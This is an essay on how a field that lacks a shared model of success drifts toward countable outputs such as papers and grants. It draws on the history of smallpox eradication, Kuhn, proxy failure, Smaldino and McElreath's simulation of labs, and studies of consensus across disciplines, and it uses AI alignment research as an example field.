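# Why a research field's strategy depends on a shared model of success

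## What is a shared model of success, and which fields need one?

People across a research field share a model of success when they accept the same account of the result the field exists to bring about and of how present work could lead there. Many fields do well without one. Those who think it matters mostly have in mind fields that aim to change something in the world, such as by reducing deaths from cancer or making artificial intelligence safe to use. They argue that researchers in such a field who have not agreed what the result would look like still need some way to decide whose work is good, so they fall back on what they can count, such as papers, grants and benchmark scores. The field can then grow for years while nobody can say whether the result is any closer.

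### The terms, and what they meant for smallpox

The campaign against smallpox illustrates each of the terms this argument relies on. In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), that all countries work together to eradicate the disease. The Assembly agreed the following year. A field's end state is the condition of the world it is trying to bring about. The campaign's end state was a world without smallpox.

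A victory condition is a test by which people could tell that they have reached the end state. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history that Frank Fenner and colleagues wrote for WHO in 1988, describes how the test for smallpox took years to settle. In 1962 WHO's Director-General suggested that a country could consider itself free of the disease after three years without a case, counting from the end of "a satisfactory vaccination programme". Expert groups that met in 1967 and 1971 dropped vaccination from the definition and asked for at least two years without a known case, in a place where health workers were actively looking for cases. Neither a country nor WHO could simply announce success, since both might seem to have a stake in the answer, so commissions of outside scientists read each country's records and visited to check for themselves. On 8 May 1980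 the delegates of all 155 member states accepted the final commission's finding that smallpox was gone. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes its programme for the following years, which began by ending smallpox vaccination for everyone except researchers at special risk.

The test differed slightly from the end state. The two-year period was arbitrary but cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found leftover outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after transmission had apparently stopped, but none later. The test also covered only illness in people, not virus stored in laboratory freezers. Some experts had wanted every stock destroyed, but nobody could have checked every freezer in the world. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, an outbreak in Birmingham, England, was linked to a university laboratory working on the virus. The commission treated it like a case brought in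 by a traveller, and certification went ahead.

For several years before 1967, health authorities instead measured progress mainly by the number of vaccinations performed, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history. That number is a proxy output, something countable that stands in for progress toward the end state. The authorities' reports of actual cases were so poor that an expert committee dismissed them as meaningless, and nobody tried to improve them.

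India's national smallpox campaign, which began in 1962, sent teams from house to house to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population, on the theory that transmission would then die out by itself. *India and the Himalayan Area*, the history's chapter on the campaign, records at least 440 million vaccinations between 1962 and 1966. Yet officials still reported 30,000 to 40,000 cases a year from 1964 to 1966, a small fraction of the real number. In one area of New Delhi, 346 people caught smallpox in the winter and spring of 1962–63, although the vaccination count equalled more than 80 percent of the area's population. Sample surveys found that 63 percent of people had been vaccinated, and that 54 percent of people had been vaccinated successfully. Some of the gap came from falsified records, and the rest from vaccinators who kept returning to the people they could reach most easily. Surveyors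 in other districts also found that schoolchildren received vaccinations as often as every six months, while the youngest children and the poorest families, among whom smallpox was most common, received none.

Drift is a gradual movement of effort toward what is rewarded and away from what the end state requires, without anyone deciding on it. Vaccinating the same schoolchildren over and over was an example, and the incentives in India strongly encouraged it. Many supervisors took a case of smallpox as proof that the local staff had vaccinated badly, and punished them for it. The staff therefore had good reason not to report cases, though the number of cases was the only number that tracked the end state. When the surveys exposed the problem, the programme's director and a WHO expert committee responded by raising the vaccination target from 80 percent to 100 percent.

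In 1967 WHO began its Intensified Programme against smallpox, and its staff planned backward from the goal of zero cases. They also set other targets. They expected 80 percent of people in each area to have a vaccination scar, and from 1974 they aimed to discover three quarters of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containing each one within 48 hours of its discovery. These targets were subordinate to the number of cases, and staff could tighten or replace them when cases failed to fall. Staff also learned that watching a few such figures closely was more useful than collecting a long list that nobody had time to analyse. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, less than eleven years after the programme began.

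The case illustrates the terms very well, but it is weaker evidence that a clear objective made the difference. Leaders of the later campaign helped write the official history, and they had reason to judge their predecessors' work harshly. Much else also changed at about the same time. The Assembly voted special funds of about $2.4 million a year, WHO's smallpox staff grew from five or six medical officers to 50 people and later to more than 100, and vaccinators got better vaccine and a simpler needle.

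### Three kinds of agreement

When people say that a field lacks agreement, they may mean that its members disagree about the goal, the method, or how to measure progress. Members agree on some of these but not others more often than one might expect.

The later smallpox campaign had a goal and a measure but no settled method. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes how the method changed. Early in 1967 William Foege, who led the work in eastern Nigeria for the US Center for Disease Control, faced an epidemic before his vaccine shipments had arrived. He gave the few doses he had to close contacts of patients, and the outbreak quickly ended. Shortly afterwards his team ran a textbook mass campaign in the city of Abakaliki and effectively vaccinated 88 percent of residents, but the city then had an outbreak of 33 cases. By the autumn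 of 1968 the American teams in West Africa had switched to searching for cases, isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them. Mali got rid of smallpox with barely 51 percent of its population vaccinated.

The goal never changed, and people could use the case count to settle their disagreement over method. Lane notes that three regencies in West Java happened to use different mixtures of mass vaccination and case-finding, and the comparison convinced the Indonesian authorities. But when the West African teams began actively searching, known cases rose at first because the teams were finding patients nobody had reported before. An official who judged staff by how few cases they reported would have mistaken that rise for failure.

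The smallpox campaign of 1959 to 1966 fits the argument less well. The World Health Assembly had voted for eradication without dissent, most health authorities agreed on mass vaccination as the method, and they largely agreed on counting vaccinations to track progress. But this measured the method rather than the goal, so a country could report high numbers and still have widespread smallpox. A field can evidently agree unanimously on an explicit goal and still drift from it. For the argument to hold, a field's members must share a goal and also know roughly how far they are from reaching it.

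People can agree on a measure without agreeing on a goal. *Lessons and Benefits* observes that people usually judge traditional health services by the training of the staff, the sophistication of the facilities and the number of patients treated. Two doctors could accept all three measures and still disagree about whether their job is to treat the patients who come to them or to improve the health of people who never come in.

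The remaining case is a field that agrees on method without a shared goal. If the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn was right, mature sciences are normally like this.

### Why a paradigm is not a victory condition

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" primarily to mean a past achievement that a scientific community treats as the foundation for its further work. Newton's *Opticks* was one for eighteenth-century physicists. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Kuhn also used the word more broadly, for the shared theory, methods and model solutions from which a field's members learn what to work on. The broader sense is more useful for comparing fields.

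Kuhn called the period before a field has a paradigm the pre-paradigm stage. Before Newton, competing schools studied light. One thought light was particles coming off objects, and another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to study light. Similarly, in the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Because researchers did not agree on what mattered, every fact seemed about equally relevant, and they mostly gathered the facts that were easiest to find. A school could make progress by its own standards, but an observer would have had trouble seeing progress in the field as a whole.

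A field with no shared model of success can look much like this, but Kuhn's own account gives reasons to doubt that a paradigm is what it needs. A paradigm gives scientists a supply of puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three uses of a model solution: researchers draw new puzzles from it, find ways to attack them, and judge proposed answers against it. None of these uses establishes when the work is finished. A virologist with an excellent paradigm could have spent a whole career solving puzzles about the smallpox virus while the disease kept spreading.

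Kuhn's chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* raises a sharper difficulty. A problem counts as a puzzle if it surely has a solution, whether or not it is important. Kuhn says that pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or designing a lasting peace, often aren't puzzles. He compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes. Someone might be able to do something with the pieces, but the attempt wouldn't be a fair test of skill. Scientists tend to set such problems aside, and Kuhn wrote that a paradigm can "even insulate the community" from socially important questions that its members cannot state with the tools they have. A field with an end state could also drift in this way, if its members agreed on nearly everything but kept solving the wrong problems.

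### Which fields the argument is about

Kuhn thought science develops as biological evolution does, moving away from primitive beginnings but not toward a set goal. A field that exists to understand something can work this way. Its members succeed when they explain what they could not explain before, and it matters less which explanation comes first. Kuhn thought natural scientists solve problems so quickly partly because they may choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. He contrasted them with engineers and many doctors, who must work on urgent problems whether or not the tools to solve them exist.

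The argument about shared models of success mainly concerns people who set out to fix a particular problem. If they choose whatever they can solve, they may produce very good work without making progress on that problem. People in every field disagree over which problems matter. The sociologist Richard Whitley called this strategic task uncertainty, which Harty and Shove (2004), in *Disciplines and their dynamics*, explain as the relative instability of a field's research goals. In a field that exists to bring about a result, this disagreement can also harm people outside the field who are waiting for that result.

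The line between the two kinds of field is blurry, and many researchers work on both sides of it. A rough way to place a field is to ask whether its members would be satisfied if they solved all their current puzzles but the world outside the field stayed the same. Cosmologists would be, but cancer researchers presumably would not.

Fields that exist to bring about a result also need research of the first kind, sometimes to find out whether the end state is possible at all. In 1915 a Rockefeller Foundation commission nominated yellow fever for worldwide eradication. In the mid-1930s researchers realised that animals also carried the virus, which made eradication unattainable, so health authorities in the Americas turned to eliminating the mosquito that spread the disease in towns. Smallpox, by contrast, had no animal host, and infected people without visible illness did not pass it on, so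 once nobody had the rash, the disease had stopped spreading. The official history points out that the same test would be useless for tuberculosis or plague. Some fields with a sensible end state may never have a victory condition as clear as the one for smallpox.

People now dispute all this most in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them from doing serious harm. Its researchers disagree about what success would be, and some doubt that the work has an end state. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents alignment as a condition that people would have to keep maintaining and renegotiating, and that no one could ever certify as done.

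## How could a missing end state turn a field toward papers and grants?

Researchers who disagree about what success would be, as those in AI alignment do, still have to decide whom to hire and what to fund. The argument that such a field turns toward papers and grants has four premises:

1. Evaluators find it hard to judge how much a piece of work contributes to the end state.
2. They find it easy to judge output, such as the number of papers or the size of grants.
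3. Jobs and funds go to people who do well on whatever evaluators can judge.
4. Newcomers learn their methods and their choice of problems from people who kept their jobs.

If all four premises hold, effort moves toward whatever work yields the most output per year, even if every researcher wants the end state. Only the first premise concerns a missing end state. The other three describe ordinary academic life and apply equally to a field with an excellent account of success. Such an account could help by making contributions easier to judge, since people who agree on what the result requires are more likely to recognise a step toward it.

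### Early versions of the argument

The sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938). He compared how much weight societies put on goals and on the approved ways of reaching them. At one extreme were groups whose members had forgotten the original purpose of their activities and treated the means as ends in themselves. He later applied the idea to officials who learn to value following the rules whatever the situation, and then adjust badly when the situation changes. Merton called this the displacement of goals. It involves a change in what people care about, which the four premises don't require, because a field's effort can also shift when some people stay and others leave.

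In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), the historian and philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz wrote about "immature and ineffective" fields that come under pressure to deliver results. In *Democratizing Science*, an interview with the Great Transition Initiative, he summarised the view of science behind the book, which is that research is a craft and that objective knowledge survives only if scientists are personally committed to doing good work.

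In a later essay, *Economics as an Elite Folk Science*, Ravetz (1994) explained how that commitment can go astray. He starts by observing that a discipline has several functions. Its members add to knowledge, train students, guide practice, and reassure powerful people that their view of the world is sound. These functions compete, and the people who run the discipline judge quality by whichever they consider most important. If a field mainly serves to provide jobs through patronage, for instance, Ravetz expects its research standards to adjust accordingly. On this view, a field that has not settled its purpose still has standards, but they may come from a function that nobody would defend in public.

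Ravetz also described how newcomers keep such standards going. A mathematical style took over American academic economics within a few years around 1950. Students then learned its techniques but little of the history of economic thought, so they could hardly see what else economics could be. He thought working through unrealistic models had become a rite of passage, after which senior economists could talk about inflation and unemployment in the same language as everyone else.

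This only weakly supports the premise that newcomers copy those who survive. The essay is a polemic, and Ravetz says he is speculating when he links the takeover to the anti-communist purges of American universities. He also admits that he confused matters in 1971 by calling economics an "immature folk science", because a field can be immature without existing mainly to reassure people.

In *Social Sciences as Sorcery* (1973), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski complained that people were mistaking volume for progress. He remarked that the social sciences were advancing faster than ever if judged by the number of conferences, publications and professionals.

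### Why evaluators need proxies

A funder who wants fewer cancer deaths cannot pay each laboratory for the deaths it prevented, because nobody knows that number. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues more generally that any competition to promote an abstract goal has to rank competitors by some proxy. Competitors may then put much of their effort into scoring well on the proxy without furthering the goal. This stays hidden as long as people also use the proxy to judge the whole system, as health authorities did with vaccination counts before 1967.

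John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call the resulting gap between proxy and goal "proxy failure" in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They begin with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a reward for each dead one. Rat catchers delivered more and more corpses, but the rat population seemed unaffected. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials paid for tails instead. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged.

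The officials had a clear end state but still needed a proxy, because they could not continuously count the rats, and a count would not have shown how much each rat catcher had contributed. John and colleagues give three general reasons why anyone pursuing a complex goal needs a proxy. People often cannot observe the goal directly, they cannot predict everything that will follow from an action, and they have to choose between options, which requires ranking them on a single scale. All three reasons support the premise that contribution is hard to judge. Agreement on an end state would help a research funder know what to look for, but the funder would still have to guess which of this year's proposals will matter in twenty years.

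According to John and colleagues, pressure toward proxy failure arises when a proxy has consequences for the people or things it ranks and can be raised in ways that do little for the goal. They expect failure to be more likely in more complicated systems, which offer more such ways, but they say that nobody has rigorously tested this. A familiar version of the idea is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and Ravetz recounts how British policymakers in the 1980s tried to control inflation through the money supply but gave up after one definition of it after another had failed.

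Proxies don't always fail. If everyone raises their count by the same proportion, the ranking stays as informative as before. Sometimes people cannot raise the proxy without also serving the goal. Evaluators may also face pressure of their own, as when a company that rewards useless work loses money. Few research funders face such direct pressure, since a foundation can support a field for decades and never learn whether its grants made a difference.

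The journal published the article with about twenty commentaries, some of which questioned how far the idea extends. One objection was that people use rules of thumb all the time without feedback ruining them, perhaps because whoever sets the rule and whoever follows it want the same thing. This matters for fields that exist to bring about a result, since funders and researchers there often share a goal. A shared goal would discourage people from deliberately gaming a count, but it would do less about a process that works through who stays in the field.

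Another commentary denied that two of the article's biological examples, runaway sexual selection and competition among newborn marsupials, were failures. It stressed that the resources needed to produce a trait affect how well the trait works as a proxy. There was also a defence of measurement, on the grounds that institutions adopted objective measures partly because personal impressions are often unjust. A hiring committee that stopped counting papers might well fall back on who had trained with whom. But commentators on academia thought that proxy failure there had gone further than the article described, with different groups making one another's failures worse and outsiders exploiting them.

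### Selection without cheating

The evidence that jobs go to researchers who publish more is suggestive but incomplete. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired as junior researchers by CNRS, the French national research agency, had published an average of 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. It also quotes Terry McGlynn, a scientist who had served on several search committees and could not remember anybody looking at a candidate's papers. McGlynn said that committees cared about how many papers a candidate had published and in which journals.

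A rising average number of papers doesn't prove that committees chose people for their totals, because scientists now write more papers with co-authors, which raises everyone's total. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many committees try to judge quality, and that volume is rarely the only thing that decides a career. They are more confident that committees count papers because merit takes time to show and busy people can compare two numbers much faster than they can read two people's work.

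Smaldino and McElreath cite statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, as evidence that the survivors' habits spread. Since 1962, methodologists have urged researchers in psychology and related fields to increase it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011 and found that average power to detect a small effect was 24 percent, with no sign of improvement. Low-powered studies are cheap, and journals prefer positive results, so a researcher can publish more by running many small studies than by running a few good ones. They also point out that common misunderstandings of statistics mostly make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that damage careers are much rarer, as we would expect if selection were at work. But researchers who knowingly cut corners could produce much the same pattern, and the reviews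 can't show which explanation is right.

So Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to find out whether selection could do it alone. It contains 100 laboratories, which differ in three ways:

- Power, *W*, is the chance that a lab's whole procedure gives a positive result when a hypothesis is true.
- Effort, *e*, runs from 1 to 100 and represents the lab's rigour in avoiding false positives.
- The replication rate is how often the lab repeats published work instead of testing something new.

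Because effort takes time, a lab with effort *e* begins a study in each round with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. If the hypothesis is false, a lab with power *W* still gets a positive result with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Every lab starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives it a 62.5 percent chance of beginning a study each round and a false positive rate of 5 percent. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and reject every negative one.

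At the end of each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again and copies the one that has earned the most from publishing. The copy inherits the original lab's traits, sometimes with a small random change, much as a successful professor's student might run a new lab in nearly the same way. Nobody in the simulation cheats or changes their methods to get ahead.

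When Smaldino and McElreath held effort fixed and let power evolve, the labs ended up getting positive results for every hypothesis. The researchers considered this unrealistic because reviewers can check at least some aspects of power. They then held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, and effort collapsed.

Under the formulas, a lab with an effort of 75 publishes about 0.08 papers per round, of which 36 percent are false. A lab with the minimum effort of 1 publishes 0.68 papers per round, of which 88 percent are false. The low-effort lab also makes more true discoveries, 0.08 per round against 0.05, but readers would have to sort through more than seven false papers for each true one.

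Replication didn't prevent this, even on very favourable terms. Journals accepted every replication, and a replication earned half as much as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly. In a simplified version of the model, careful labs could do better on average once replication was common enough. But a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. Their methods spread because the highest scorers are the most likely to reproduce.

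The simulation shows that, given these incentives, selection can lower standards without any dishonesty. It fits a field without an end state less closely, because every new hypothesis in the simulation is equally important, so the labs' methods get worse but their choice of problems cannot. The simulated scientists also have a clear goal, to find out what is true, but nobody can tell true findings from false ones when handing out rewards. Smaldino and McElreath discuss the choice of problems only briefly, warning that researchers who want to spend years on a complex question may end up without jobs.

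### A hard problem and an easy one

A simple calculation shows how selection could also change what people work on. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has given a similar account of his own field, but the arithmetic would apply to any field.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Half work on a hard problem and have a 5 percent chance of getting a result each year. The other half work on an easy problem and have a 60 percent chance. At the end of the year, everyone without a result leaves, and copies of the people with results take their places. On average, 2.5 people will have a result on the hard problem and 30 will have one on the easy problem, so the hard problem's share of the field falls from 50 percent to about 8 percent. After another year, it is under 1 percent. In a field this small, the hard problem could easily vanish in the second year, because if eight people are still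 working on it, there is about a two in three chance that none of them gets a result.

Evaluators could counteract this by giving more credit for a hard result. Suppose they reassign all 100 posts each year in proportion to the credit each group has earned. The hard problem's share of the field then depends on how much more they credit a hard result than an easy one:

| Credit for a hard result (easy result = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
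|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.7% | effectively 0% |
| 10 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 62.5% | 74% | 99% |

Hard and easy problems break even when a hard result earns 12 times the credit, because an easy result is 12 times as likely. Evaluators who gave 10 times the credit would probably consider themselves strong supporters of difficult work, but it would still shrink to a seventh of the field within a decade. At 20 times the credit, work on the easy problem would nearly disappear, which would be a mistake if the end state required results on both problems.

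This remedy depends above all on evaluators being able to judge value. They would have to recognise that a result matters to the end state and know that it is worth about twenty easy results rather than about ten. Enough of them would also have to agree. If half the evaluators gave a hard result a credit of 20 and the other half gave it 1, the average would be 10.5 and the hard problem's share would shrink. About 58 percent would have to see its value to keep that share steady. A minority could be right about the end state and still fail to prevent the decline, which is one reason to want a shared model of success. But agreement doesn't protect a field from error. If evaluators gave twenty times the credit to a hard problem that contributed nothing, that problem would take over the field just as fast.

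The rules for keeping a post also matter. If everyone with a result keeps their post and credit only determines who fills the vacancies, a credit of 20 is too low to maintain the hard problem's share. That share falls to about 45 percent in the first year and keeps falling, because 95 percent of the people working on the problem lose their posts every year. Evaluators would have to give a hard result more than 28.5 times the credit of an easy one for the hard problem's share to grow.

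Longer contracts would reduce the disadvantage without requiring anyone to judge value. If evaluators waited five years and asked only whether a person had produced any result, about 23 percent of those on the hard problem would pass, against 99 percent of the others. The odds would then fall about 4.4-fold every five years, instead of twelvefold every year.

Real fields would probably move much more slowly than this. Many researchers have permanent posts, some do easy work to support the hard work they do on the side, and students don't always follow their supervisors. Researchers can also switch problems, which could speed up the shift or slow it down.

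### AI tools make papers cheaper

AI writing tools have made papers easier to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv (fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To detect AI use, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for the same signs in newer abstracts. They counted authors as adopters from their first abstract with these signs. After adoption, these authors posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted the tools.

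Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused all of this. People chose whether to use them, and an author in a productive period posts more papers, any of which could mark them as an adopter. But the data cover early tools, and the researchers expect later ones to have much larger effects. AI assistance is now normal in some fields, such as biomedicine (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 2026).

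The tools may also have made quality harder to judge. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance for papers with them. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Writing well used to take effort, so readers could use it to help judge how much care had gone into the work. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers who can no longer rely on it will give more weight to an author's pedigree and institution.

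That doesn't make AI-assisted papers worse in general. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics papers, links AI assistance to more focused presentation, broader citation and authors from more parts of the world, but cautions that this doesn't prove the science is better. Kusumegi and colleagues found that output increased most among researchers with Asian names, many of whom had presumably been spending more time than native speakers on writing in English. Their earlier paper counts may have understated their ability.

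Whether making papers easier to produce speeds up drift depends on which papers become easier. If the tools raised everyone's output by half, paper counts would rise and the ranking would stay the same. But in the example above, writing is probably a larger share of the work on the easy problem. If the tools raised the chance of an easy result from 60 to 90 percent and left the hard problem at 5 percent, the odds would fall eighteenfold a year instead of twelvefold. Tools that helped people solve the hard problem, rather than write about it, would slow the drift.

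So far there is little sign that AI has narrowed the range of topics scientists study. Hao and colleagues had argued that it increases individual scientists' impact but narrows the focus of science as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, taking greater overlap in terminology between pairs of papers to mean less diversity. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell almost steadily in computer science, but the fall began long before language models were widely used, as researchers gathered around subjects such as deep learning. In health and life sciences, most of an apparent sharper fall after 2022 disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases that came from standard sections on matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

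Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that scientists were citing more broadly. Adopters were about 12 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly newer and no more famous than before.

These results count against a general narrowing of science since 2022, but they are weaker evidence about drift. A group working on a hard version of a problem would use much the same terminology as a group working on an easy version, and cite many of the same works. Large numbers of researchers could therefore move from the hard version to the easy one without changing either measure much.

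## Do fields with more agreement make more progress?

If disagreement about the goal makes a field drift, fields whose members agree should make more progress. Researchers have compared agreement across fields since the early 1970s, but they have mostly measured agreement about theory and method, and the outcomes they recorded were mostly money, jobs and publications.

### Fields that pay in reputation

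Whitley, who coined the term strategic task uncertainty, set out his theory in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984). He treated a research field as a work organisation that turns resources into new knowledge. Universities supply its members with salaries, facilities and students, but they earn their reputations from one another. Harty and Shove explain that researchers build a reputation by producing something new and getting colleagues to accept it, which means relating it to concepts and methods they already share. Whoever controls reputations therefore greatly influences what researchers work on.

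Whitley described fields by how much their members depend on one another and how uncertain their work is. He divided each of these in two:

- Functional dependence is how closely researchers must follow standard ideas, procedures and results to win recognition.
- Strategic dependence is how far they must go to persuade colleagues that their work is significant.
- Technical task uncertainty is how hard it is to predict what a piece of research will produce.
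- Strategic task uncertainty is how far they disagree about which problems matter.

Rating each of the four factors high or low gives 16 combinations. Whitley thought nine were unlikely to occur, which left seven types of field. A field can have low technical uncertainty but high strategic uncertainty. For example, two laboratories could agree on how to sequence a gene but disagree about whether the sequence is needed.

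Strategic uncertainty tends to be high where researchers can write for many audiences and get money from many sources. If a field's leaders ignore someone's work, that person can build a reputation elsewhere, so the leaders cannot hold everyone to a short list of problems. Whitley expected local circumstances to shape more of the work in fields with high task uncertainty, and fewer systematic research programmes to span several universities.

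Management studies fits this description well. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (Foss, 2007) calls it an "adhocracy" because it lacks model solutions, shared ways of attacking problems and a clear ranking of who is eminent. Foss places physics and economics at the other extreme. *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (Pfeffer, 1993) cites a study that asked 105 people what research the field would most need over the next 10 to 15 years. Of their 146 suggestions, 106 came from only one person each. Pfeffer also observed that the field's main scholarly association gave awards for new concepts but none for testing or rejecting old ones. Scholars also disagreed about whether they should serve business and government or people without power.

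By 2007 Foss thought that shared methods and a ranking of subfields were emerging, though he was going by conversations and conferences.

Whitley's theory predicts how a field will organise itself, but not how much it will find out. Harty and Shove point out that the theory hardly addresses the content of research or how priorities from outside academia shape research. Strategic uncertainty might be low simply because a small elite controls the journals and the money, and perhaps nobody outside the field needs the elite's favourite problems solved.

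### The evidence Pfeffer collected

Pfeffer believed that a field needs some consensus to accumulate knowledge, but that consensus alone is not enough. He gathered about two decades of studies comparing fields with more and less consensus.

Many of these studies relied on a measure by Lodahl and Gordon, who in 1972 surveyed professors and department heads in 20 departments in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. Respondents ranked those four fields, along with biology, economics and psychology, by how much consensus each had over its laws, theory and methods, and they largely agreed on the ranking. The social scientists also reported less agreement than the physical scientists about what to teach and what to require for a degree.

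A survey like this might capture only a field's reputation for agreement, so other researchers looked for indirect signs. One was the length of doctoral dissertations and their abstracts, since people who share a vocabulary need fewer words to explain themselves. Another was the length of the longest chain of prerequisite courses. A scale built from such signs correlated above 0.8 with the survey results, but across only seven fields.

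Lodahl and Gordon found that the physical sciences received much more money than the social sciences, even after allowing for the size and quality of departments. Money was also more concentrated in the physical sciences, where distinguished departments had three times the funding of weaker ones, compared with one and a half times in the social sciences. Pfeffer thought that scattering money and talent held the social sciences back. Lodahl and Gordon were less sure, since the money might be scattered because the best people were.

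Journals differed even more. The sociologist Lowell Hargens studied 30 of them and found that physical and biological science journals typically accepted 60 percent or more of submissions, while journals in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science accepted 20 percent or fewer. He ruled out a shortage of space as the main reason because rejection rates had hardly changed over the years, even when the number of submissions changed substantially. Disagreement among reviewers is a more plausible reason, since two reviewers' recommendations on the same paper correlated at only about 0.25 at most major social science journals.

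Personal connections also seemed to matter more where agreement was weak. In those fields, a university's share of grants from the US National Science Foundation depended more on whether it had people on the advisory board, and its share of journal articles depended more on whether it had people on the editorial board. Both results held after controlling for university size and quality. In a study of seven fields, chief editors of social science journals were also more inclined to appoint people from their own universities to their boards.

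These last findings support only part of the argument about papers and grants. Pfeffer and a colleague found that research productivity had a larger effect on pay in fields with more agreement, and an earlier study found the same for publications and a department's prestige. If evaluators fall back on counting when they can't agree on value, publications should have mattered most in fields with little agreement. Evaluators in those fields apparently relied less on counts and more on whom they knew, which suggests that people need some agreement before they will trust a count. Relying on connections can also pull effort away from the goal, and Pfeffer thought it led researchers to spend time on academic politics.

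### What else could explain the pattern

All of this concerns agreement on theory and method. Pfeffer distinguished five things researchers can disagree about: the field's goals and important questions, how to measure things, how to collect and analyse data, which theories to use, and how to decide which approach is better. He thought a field that disagreed on all five would almost certainly make no real progress, but that variety in theory and method could be useful if people agreed on the goals and on rules for settling disputes. Such agreement is close to a shared model of success, although his goals were questions to answer rather than changes to bring about in the world. The studies he collected don't separate agreement on goals from the other kinds, so they cannot show whether it matters most.

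The outcomes are also poor measures of progress. A well-funded department may discover little, and a journal can accept most of what it receives without any of it being important. Pfeffer argued that the advantages reinforce one another, because fields with more agreement get more money, do more research and so learn faster. The step from more research to faster learning needs evidence. The closest he came to a measure of knowledge was a review of industrial and organisational psychology, which found that the relationships researchers reported on a set of topics had grown weaker over time. This may mean that the field was failing to build on what it knew, but better methods can also shrink an effect that early studies exaggerated.

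Physicists may be both more successful and more likely to agree because particles are more predictable than people. Success could also lead to agreement, since researchers have less reason to argue about theories once one of them works. With so few fields in the comparison, almost any difference between the physical and social sciences could produce the same results. For example, expensive equipment might explain why money is more concentrated in physics.

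Pfeffer replied to the point about subject matter that economists and sociologists both study people, yet economists agree far more. Political science had the least agreement of the fields in the 1972 survey, but its members took up many of the methods and assumptions of economics, and by 1993 Pfeffer counted it among the more unified social sciences. A field can evidently become more unified while its subject stays the same. Pfeffer gives no evidence on whether political scientists learned more as a result, and he acknowledges that some of them thought the field had lost something in the change.

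He also suspected that close-knit groups had produced the consensus in economics and political science by deliberately taking over positions of power and imposing their views. Such agreement could bring in money and speed up peer review whether or not the views were correct. Astley (1985), in *Administrative science as socially constructed truth*, had already argued that institutions give a "stamp of scientific authenticity" to whatever a field defines as true.

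Better measurements might settle some of this, but they are hard to make. Gläser (2018), in *Accounting for field-specific research practices in surveys*, writes that Whitley's concepts of functional dependence and technical uncertainty are difficult to turn into survey questions and don't distinguish research practices well enough. Most surveys ask people only to name their discipline, yet theorists in physics, chemistry and biology may have more in common with one another than with experimenters in their own disciplines. Gläser suggests asking about everyday experience, such as how likely someone else is to formulate the same research problem and solve it first. Existing comparisons of progress across fields don't seem to use such direct questions.

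### Van Maanen's reply

Pfeffer's article began as a 1992 address to fellow organisation theorists. A year later John Van Maanen of MIT gave the same annual address and used it to attack Pfeffer's. He published his own address as *Crossroads Style as Theory* (1995). De Cock and Jeanes quote him in *Questioning Consensus, Cultivating Conflict* calling Pfeffer's view "insufferably smug" and "extraordinarily naive as to how science actually works".

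Van Maanen thought the field's problem was that it imitated science too much. According to AcaWiki's *Style as theory*, most of his article is about Karl Weick, an organisation theorist who wrote rambling, literary essays and often avoided explicit definitions. Van Maanen believed Weick's work owed much of its value to this style, which a stricter field might not have tolerated.

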